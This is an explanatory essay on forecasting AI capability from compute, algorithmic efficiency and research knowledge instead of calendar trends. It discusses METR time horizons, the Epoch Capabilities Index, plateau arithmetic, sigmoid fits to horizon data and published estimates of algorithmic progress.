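# Modelling AI progress against compute, efficiency and knowledge instead of calendar time, with self-improvement included

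## Plotting AI progress against inputs instead of dates

Input-based forecasting of artificial intelligence (AI) estimates what level of capability a given amount of computing power and research knowledge would produce, then separately estimates when that much of each will exist. The more familiar method plots some measure of AI performance against calendar time, fits a line, and reads off the year in which the line crosses a level of interest. Both methods produce a date, but the calendar method cannot account for a change in the supply of chips, money or researchers, because time is its only input variable.

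In this approach, dates determine inputs, inputs determine capability, and capability may in turn affect how fast the inputs grow, since a capable AI system can do some of the research that produces the next one. A 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, includes the first two of these effects but not the third. Every input follows its own historical trend, regardless of what AI can do at the time. The model starts from the cost of the largest training run, about $61 million in 2023, and assumes spending grows until it nears a cap tied to the size of the world economy. It multiplies that spending by the number of arithmetic operations a dollar buys and by a factor for better algorithms, then compares the product with an estimate of what "transformative" AI would require, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The forecast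 year is the first in which the product exceeds the requirement.

Forecasters used the first two links decades earlier, before they had any trend in general AI performance to extrapolate, by estimating the required computing power from biology. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, compared the human retina with robot vision programs. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections ten times a second, and a program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, and Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. His date was for the hardware, but he thought AI performance keeps pace with the machines researchers can get. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used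 similar estimates to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), an update from the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, lists early predictions for human-level AI itself. Moravec predicted 2010 when writing in 1988 and 2040 when writing in 1999, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, both settled on the late 2020s in about 2000. The update calls the method's track record surprisingly good, though Moravec deserves less of the credit because his date moved thirty years in eleven. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, put the most likely year at 2025, the mean at 2028 and a 90% range at 2018 to 2036, but by then he thought computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. A threshold in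 raw operations doesn't account for algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 included it by counting better algorithms as if they were extra compute.

### Compute, and what multiplies it

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, not adjusted for better algorithms. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In Epoch AI's 2023 model, a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a $61 million training run used roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

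An AI company uses its compute in three ways. Training compute makes a model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, for example by doing a few hundred small training runs to find out whether a new way of filtering web text helps. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as agents that do the company's own programming. All three draw on the same chips, so predicting how fast a company's models will improve requires knowing how it divides its compute as well as the total. *AI Futures* includes this constraint in its first milestone, an "automated coder" that can replace a project's entire coding staff using 5% of the project's compute.

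Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older one's performance. A method that reaches a given test score with a tenth of the compute has an efficiency of 10 relative to its predecessor. A newsletter from Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models to illustrate this. Training gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute as training GPT-3, from 2020, but gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Reaching that score with 2020 methods would have taken a much larger training run. The term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading because the gain includes the effect of better training data, which may account for most of it.

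Effective compute puts the two together:

E = C × S

where C is training compute and S is algorithmic efficiency, in units of a fixed reference year's methods. Take the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. In experiments that Epoch AI reviews, the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP. A Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP therefore has an effective compute of 6.3 × 10¹⁵ in LSTM units.

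At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the gain was 26×. The formula treats S as a property of the methods alone, but here S also grows with C. Writing E = C × S with one value of S for each year is therefore a simplification, and published estimates of how fast S grows, most of them several-fold a year, rely on it.

The knowledge stock is the accumulated results of past research. It rises with cumulative research effort, which combines human labour, AI labour and experiment compute. Nobody can count knowledge directly, so forecasters usually measure it by the efficiency it produces, and S stands for both. If two independent discoveries each halve the compute a model needs, together they give S = 4, and S stays at 4 after the chips that ran the experiments are scrapped. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the AI company Anthropic has called such discoveries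 "compute multipliers", and that each new one takes more work to find than the last. The stock therefore does not grow in proportion to research effort.

### Putting capability on a scale

Effective compute belongs on the horizontal axis. For the vertical one, forecasters mostly use one of two measures.

The first is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons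 of Frontier AI Models*.

That number describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes. An agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. GPT-5's even chance of success on two-hour tasks is also an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and nearly all of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours with little prior context.

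The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score fitted to results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer tell them apart, so the ECI combines many benchmarks, 41 in the version that Epoch AI documents. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, a statistical method examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams. It uses the results of models that have taken the same tests to estimate how hard each test is, and a model earns a higher score by doing well on the harder ones.

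Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI, which is used for some of the most important measurements of 2026.

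No single number measures everything people mean by capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Forecasting that a model will reach some ECI score by some year is therefore a weaker claim than forecasting that it will do a particular job.

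### What a trend by date leaves out

The best-known trend by date is METR's. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. By early 2026 growth had sped up, and *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data, put the current pace at about tenfold a year.

Cotra's experience shows how such a bend affects a forecast. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up and guessed 24. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that seven weeks later the next model in the series had measured about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the 12-hour figure itself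 should not be relied on. In May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

Better measurement would help, but it would not establish what caused the bend. The slope of a calendar trend depends on how much capability each extra unit of input adds and how fast the inputs are growing. Several changes in either could have steepened the line, and they imply different futures. From 2024 AI companies put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. If that explains the faster pace, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget, because its share cannot keep multiplying.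 *METR Time Horizons* expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. If the cause is AI speeding up AI research, the line may steepen further. *AI Futures* raises another possibility, that each doubling of the time horizon takes less input than the one before, in which case the line would curve upwards even with steady inputs. It also lists reasons the line could bend down, including limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy. All of these possibilities can fit the same points on a calendar chart, so a forecaster needs to know what happened to the inputs to choose between them.

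### A milestone at 1,000 times today's effective compute

Suppose that some milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. That figure says what the inputs must buy, and it contains no date. To get one, suppose also that training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year. These rates are illustrative. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year, and the wait is

log 1,000 ÷ log 12 ≈ 2.8 years.

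If compute growth falls to 1.5× a year, perhaps because chip factories or investors cannot keep up, and efficiency growth stays the same, effective compute grows 4.5× a year. The wait becomes log 1,000 ÷ log 4.5, or about 4.6 years, although the milestone stays at the same point on the input axis. A forecaster who had fitted a calendar trend to the faster years would predict the milestone 1.8 years too early, even if they knew exactly how much effective compute it required.

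The requirement is usually the less certain number, though, and the table shows what happens if it is ten times higher. The last row adds a slowdown in efficiency growth.

| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year | Wait for 1,000× | Wait for 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 4.6 years | 6.1 years |
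| 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 6.3 years | 8.4 years |

When inputs grow quickly, a tenfold error in estimating the inputs a milestone requires shifts its predicted date by about eleven months. In the slowest-growth case, the shift is more than two years. Forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten about what a milestone requires can therefore predict nearly the same date, provided they all expect inputs to keep growing quickly.

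The first two rows assume that compute and efficiency grow independently, which is the weakest part of the example. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, as Cotra points out, so a squeeze on compute would probably slow efficiency growth too. The third row accounts for this, although the fall to 2× is again only an illustration.

Capability can also affect research effort, through the last link of the chain. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which a higher ECI adds research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the ECI again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed most of a recent speed-up at that company to AI, so the loop is already more than a theoretical possibility. Once the loop is strong enough to matter, dividing one logarithm by another no longer gives the date,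 because the growth rate of S depends on how capable the AI already is and the model has to recalculate it at every step.

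## Plateaus and breakthroughs on a resource axis

The 1,000× milestone was a single point on the input axis. Forecasting what AI can do before or beyond that point requires the whole curve of capability against effective compute. The horizontal axis is normally logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies effective compute by ten. When inputs grow by a constant factor every year, each step takes the same amount of time, and the curve keeps its shape when converted to dates. When input growth changes, the conversion stretches or compresses the curve, which makes plateaus in particular easy to misread.

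### Smooth curves, S-curves and thresholds

The smoothest curve is the one for prediction error. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its average error, or loss, falls with compute roughly as a power law:

L(E) = L₀ + A × E^(−a)

Here L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since text is partly unpredictable, and A and a are constants that researchers fit to training runs. If a is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about 11% of the error above L₀, and halving that error takes about a millionfold increase. The curve gets steadily shallower but never jumps or goes flat. Nobody can predict what an 11% reduction will let a model do.

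Benchmark scores are easier to interpret, and they follow a different curve. A model that is far too weak for a test scores near zero (or near chance, on multiple-choice questions), and one that is far too strong scores near 100%. The stretch in between usually resembles a logistic curve, or S-curve:

P(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m))), where x = log₁₀ E

The midpoint m is where the model scores 50%, and k sets the steepness. With k = 2, a model scores 12% one order of magnitude below the midpoint, 88% one order above it and 98% two orders above. The first order of magnitude above the midpoint adds 38 points and the second adds only 10, but each multiplies the odds of a correct answer, P ÷ (1 − P), by 7.4. Scores on any single benchmark will therefore eventually plateau, whether or not the models have stopped improving.

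If k is 20, the score climbs from 12% to 88% while effective compute grows by only about 60%, which looks like a sudden jump on most charts. Jumps also appear when a task has many steps that must all succeed. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the share of ten-step tasks it completes from 11% to 60%.

Researchers debated such jumps a few years ago as "emergent" abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which smaller models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) attributed most of the jumps to all-or-nothing marking. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly. This smoother trend makes some jumps more predictable, but a person who needs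 correct sums still faces a threshold, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong.

The remaining shape is a series of S-curves, in which progress from one method levels off and another method takes over. If the new method only raises algorithmic efficiency S, AI moves further right along the same curve. If the old method could never have produced the new results at any scale, no efficiency multiplier describes the change, and the forecaster has to draw a new curve. It is hard to know which has happened, because developers rarely pay to train an obsolete design at large scale just to find its limit.

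### How long a plateau lasts

Suppose capability is flat between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ units of effective compute and then jumps. The plateau is two orders of magnitude wide, so it lasts 2 ÷ log₁₀ g years, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

| Effective compute growth per year | Length of the plateau | Orders of magnitude crossed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.0 years | 2.0 |
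| 3× | 4.2 years | 0.95 |
| 1.5× | 11.4 years | 0.35 |

All three rows describe the same technology. At 10× annual growth, an observer who gives up on it after two flat years does so just as the jump arrives. At 3× growth, the same observer has seen less than half of the plateau, so two flat years are much weaker evidence about what lies beyond it. A discovery that multiplies efficiency by ten, on top of the usual growth, would cross half the plateau at once and save 2.1 years at the 3× rate.

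Suppose instead that the curve has no plateau, and capability rises by five points for every order of magnitude of effective compute. If a chip shortage holds growth in effective compute to 1.1× a year for two years, the total increase is 21%. That adds about 0.4 points, probably too little to distinguish from measurement error. The calendar chart again shows a flat line, but this time more chips would end it immediately.

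A plateau in capability over time can come from the shape of the curve of capability against resources or from slower growth in inputs, and the only way to tell is to look at the inputs. If effective compute grew a hundredfold while capability stood still, the curve is flat over that range, but a plateau during which effective compute barely grew is no evidence about the curve's shape.

### One new idea or many small ones

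People who expect current methods to level off tend to argue from the history of technology. Nobody invented the aeroplane by modifying carriages, or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Horses were the best personal transport until cars replaced them, and horse-breeding contributed nothing to the car. By analogy, they expect large language models (LLMs) to improve until they reach the limit of their design, and further progress to come from research that is currently out of favour. They also give little weight to rising benchmark scores, because most benchmarks have answers a computer can check, and the skills they test are the easiest to train.

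The opposing view is that progress comes from many small gains. The usual example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 using 21 innovations, which touched almost every part of the model and its training code. That is an average speedup of about 14% per innovation, since 1.14²¹ is roughly 15. If frontier AI progresses the same way, with even more places to look for gains, then no single idea matters very much and overall progress should be smooth.

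Both camps cite the Transformer as evidence. It was a new design, but it combined several ideas, including its central mechanism, attention, which researchers had introduced about three years earlier for machine translation. The long-run trend in language models' prediction error shows no obvious jump when the Transformer arrived, only a possible change of slope. A new design often starts worse than the mature one it will replace and takes over once it is slightly better. Cars around 1910, for example, were only a little better than horses. Performance can therefore improve smoothly even when the design changes completely, so both camps may be right about the history.

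They still disagree about whether LLMs have a ceiling below the milestone in question. The speedrun cannot settle this, because it measures only how much faster people can reach an error level that the original code could already achieve.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long a replacement would take if LLMs do have such a ceiling. It uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In the law's usual mathematical form, if the last comparable breakthrough came T years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next one is T ÷ (T + t). The Transformer is nine years old, which gives a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of waiting three years or less. For a breakthrough as large as deep learning itself, which the essay dates to 2010, the median wait is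 16 years, with a 25% chance of waiting about five years or less. Many people who think LLMs are sufficient expect to wait about that long anyway.

The essay also argues that a new method would spread quickly. Most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now already have the computers. They also have proposals they would try as soon as LLMs stopped improving.

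However, the same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next Transformer and more than 48 for the next deep learning. The argument therefore gives good reason to keep early dates in a forecast, but little reason to treat the delay as negligible. The formula also measures the wait in years, although research effort is the more natural unit. If effort had doubled every two years since 2017, the field would repeat all its work since then in just 1.9 years, and the median wait would shrink accordingly. The essay responds that ideas also get harder to find, which has usually kept the time between advances roughly constant, but it predicts that advances in AI will come faster because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

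### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026 three researchers argued that a levelling-off might already be visible. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve, also called a sigmoid, to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

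Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, on 6 June 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had also tried a sigmoid in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, but found an inflection point far in the future.

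The two teams measured error differently, which affects the result. METR's exponential trend minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. The sigmoid from Ge and colleagues minimises errors in the horizon itself. A half-hour error therefore counts the same for GPT-5 as for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, and the few newest models largely determine the curve. By that measure, the sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two fits had different goals and their own had more parameters.

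They also built a model with stacked curves, in which the horizon depends on a base model's ability b multiplied by a boost from reasoning q:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × q(d))

"Reasoning" here means training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 did from 2024. Each component follows its own sigmoid, which inflects in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops. A trend can therefore stay exponential even if every method behind it levels off, as long as new methods keep arriving.

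Later measurements allow a test of the single sigmoid. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. According to METR figures cited by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, the leading horizons around June 2025 were 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the fitted curve passed near those points, its ceiling was between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had measured about five hours by January 2026, and its successor measured about 12. By November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported horizons of about a working week, roughly ten times the ceiling.

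Changes in measurement could explain part of that gap. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage would put it between 4.7 and 5.7 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing the 40-hour figure by 2.3 still leaves 17 hours, three times the raised ceiling, so the single sigmoid has failed.

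The stacked version is harder to dismiss. In it, reasoning's contribution could at most double after the June 2026 inflection. At the pace Faisal gives, doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have nearly tripled between then and METR's November update. But better base models could account for some of that growth, and a trend fitted over a longer period is weak evidence about any particular five months. Ge and colleagues offered their curves to show how fragile long extrapolations are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Even if one curve failed, there could still be a ceiling later. And because they plot against release date, even a correct inflection point would not have shown whether the method was reaching its limit or the inputs were growing more slowly.

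### The acceleration that came with reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested curve shapes more carefully. It fitted eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data only, scored it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. In such a test, a curve with many parameters gains no advantage from overfitting the earlier data.

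Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, two straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, described the data best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The exception was WeirdML, on which a single straight line did best. Its rules give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have trained for less heavily. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

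One would expect a higher starting point and a steeper slope early in a new S-curve, but faster-growing inputs could also produce them. Over the same months, companies were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning and for longer reasoning at the time of use. Epoch AI cautions that its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models combines these changes. *METR Time Horizons* expected a slowdown once companies could no longer keep multiplying that compute. It had not appeared in the time-horizon trend by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

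The apparent pattern of progress also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single step up at its model Mythos, with no change of pace before or after. He finds sustained acceleration the better reading once the unreleased models in METR's assessment of the company are included.

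### Capability has no natural vertical scale

Some critics object that calling capability growth linear, exponential or accelerating assumes a scale that does not exist. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but no known unit of AI capability is constant in this way. A chart can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

The time horizon curves steeply upwards when plotted in hours, but its logarithm is much closer to a straight line, and so is the ECI. Going from 5 hours to 12, as Anthropic did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, adds more hours than all earlier progress in AI put together. In doublings, it is a step of about 1.3, similar to many earlier ones. Both descriptions are correct, and someone who sees steeply diminishing returns to compute can be looking at the same data as someone who sees exponential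 progress. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of doublings to the horizon, and effective compute grows exponentially, then the horizon grows exponentially too, even though each doubling takes more additional compute than the last.

The ECI's units look more principled, but they rest on an assumption. The index supposes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(s × (C − D))

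where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, s is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function again. With s = 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, purely because of the logistic function. Another S-shaped function could fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. The effect on the overall picture is small, though. ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so changing the function mostly rearranges the details.

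A more serious worry is that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish the models of their day. If the range of ability that new benchmarks cover changes over time, the index can bend even when models improve steadily, or hide a real change in their rate of improvement. The ECI can separate changes in the benchmarks from changes in model progress only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shape once shifted and stretched. The acceleration that Epoch AI found could therefore be partly an artefact that several measures share, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation than it looks.

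Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from METR's own data that a tenfold increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a curve instead, using the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, and predicted success on unseen tasks better. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. They do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

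Some conclusions hold on any vertical scale that keeps models in the same order. A truly flat stretch stays flat, and a ceiling remains a ceiling. Threshold forecasts are also fairly safe, because the effective compute at which a model first passes a particular test doesn't depend on the vertical scale. A good test therefore matters more for these forecasts than a perfect unit. Inflection points, however, can depend on the scale. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid has one when plotted in hours but none when plotted as a logarithm, where it bends downwards throughout.

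### Why good tests are getting scarce

By late 2026 good tests were scarce. When a model passes nearly every task, few failures remain to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so small differences in results produce large differences in the estimated time horizon. That is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses.

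Longer tasks would help, but someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and Nguyen and Fithian report that it used an expert's estimate instead. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data, and named it as the only one that might change the trend.

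In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are closer to what research requires, but people have to mark them, which is slow and leaves more room for disagreement than an automatic check. Even on ordinary software work, METR found in earlier studies that agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

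AI can reach a time-horizon threshold on benchmarks well before it reaches the same threshold in ordinary research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

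## Measuring algorithmic efficiency in units of compute

Any forecast in effective compute needs values for the algorithmic efficiency, S, and its growth rate. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they infer both by comparing how well different methods perform at different training budgets.

### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To compare an older training method with a newer one, researchers train several models with each, using different amounts of compute, and plot performance against training compute on a logarithmic scale. A horizontal line at a chosen level of performance shows how much compute each method needs to reach it. The ratio of the two amounts is the compute multiplier.

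Suppose the old method scores 50 on some capability scale with 10²³ FLOP and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The new method reaches 50 with 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the multiplier is 10²³ ÷ (2.5 × 10²²) = 4. If the new method also gains 10 points per tenfold increase, the multiplier is 4 at every score. A 10²³ FLOP run with the new method then scores about 56, and the old method would need 4 × 10²³ FLOP to match it. If the methods are two years apart, efficiency doubled each year. Economists often give such rates in log points, the natural logarithm of the annual factor, so a doubling is 0.69.

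If the new line is steeper and gains 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the multiplier is still 4 at a score of 50, but it is 5.9 at 60 and 12.6 at 80, so no single value of S describes the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the multiplier as a function f(C). A run with the new method on C ÷ f(C) FLOP matches a run with the old method on C FLOP. The usual S is the value of f at one chosen budget.

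Measuring each innovation separately and multiplying the results seems to exaggerate the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues changed a small Transformer one component at a time and measured the gain from each change. Multiplied together with the gain from switching from the LSTM, these came to 21.7×. When they compared the complete modern Transformer with the LSTM directly, the gain was only 7.9×. They compare the problem to swapping car parts. A Model T engine might work far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time makes each modern part look more important than it was.

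### What the published estimates measure

Most estimates measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is an early example, cited by Gundlach and colleagues. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7× a year.

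*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) provides the standard historical figure for language models. Rerunning hundreds of old models at new scales was impractical, so Ho and colleagues took 231 published models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model relating prediction error to model size, the amount of training data and the date. They found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every eight months, which is usually rounded to a gain of 3× a year. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. The figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the fit assumes that every developer's methods are equally good at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objects that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine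 times slower.

Inference costs give a more recent estimate. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 5.3× a year among models that offered a new best combination of price and score. Some of that fall could come from companies cutting their profit margins, so the researchers also analysed open-weight models separately. Anyone can download these models and sell access to them, so competition should keep prices close to cost. Prices for open-weight models fell 4.6× a year. Dividing by the improvement in hardware leaves 3.2× a year, or 1.17 log points, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

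This result depends heavily on the choice of models. When the same regression includes every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted figure is 0.85×, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. The restricted sample better indicates what is technically possible, since many developers optimise for things other than the price of a GPQA score, but 35 data points over 19 months are weak evidence for a long-run trend.

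The highest estimates measure how quickly other developers catch up after someone first reaches a level of capability. One analysis, included in Epoch AI's literature survey, used models released from 2023 to 2025 and an index of ten benchmarks. At each of a dozen score thresholds, the analyst picked out the models that had set a new record for the least training compute and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a threshold fell by between 2× and 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. An average weighted by the analyst's judgement was 57×, which is the source of the claim that catching up takes 60× less compute each year.

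A critic replied that the result depended mainly on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both were widely believed to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to match with less compute. When the analyst removed them, the average fell from 57× to 44× and the median did not change. The critic withdrew the claim, though that is still a large drop for removing two models. Other objections were stronger. Newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to run because it writes much more text per answer.

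The analyst's overall guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. The critic forecast a fall of about 13× over the following year for one score, so their estimates were closer than one would expect from their argument.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is somewhere in the middle. Its main approach assumes that

capability = k × log C + b

where b represents the quality of a developer's methods. The researchers estimated the slope k from a few families of models, such as Meta's Llama series, whose members differ mainly in compute. They then attributed any remaining rise in capability to b. This gives about 6× a year, although the answer ranges from 2× to 50× depending on which family supplies the slope.

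| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a fixed prediction accuracy | 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, open models, adjusted for hardware | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5×–6.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a fixed capability score | Recent models | 6× | 2×–50× |
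| Catch-up analysis | Least training compute for a fixed benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted average) | 2×–30,000× across thresholds |

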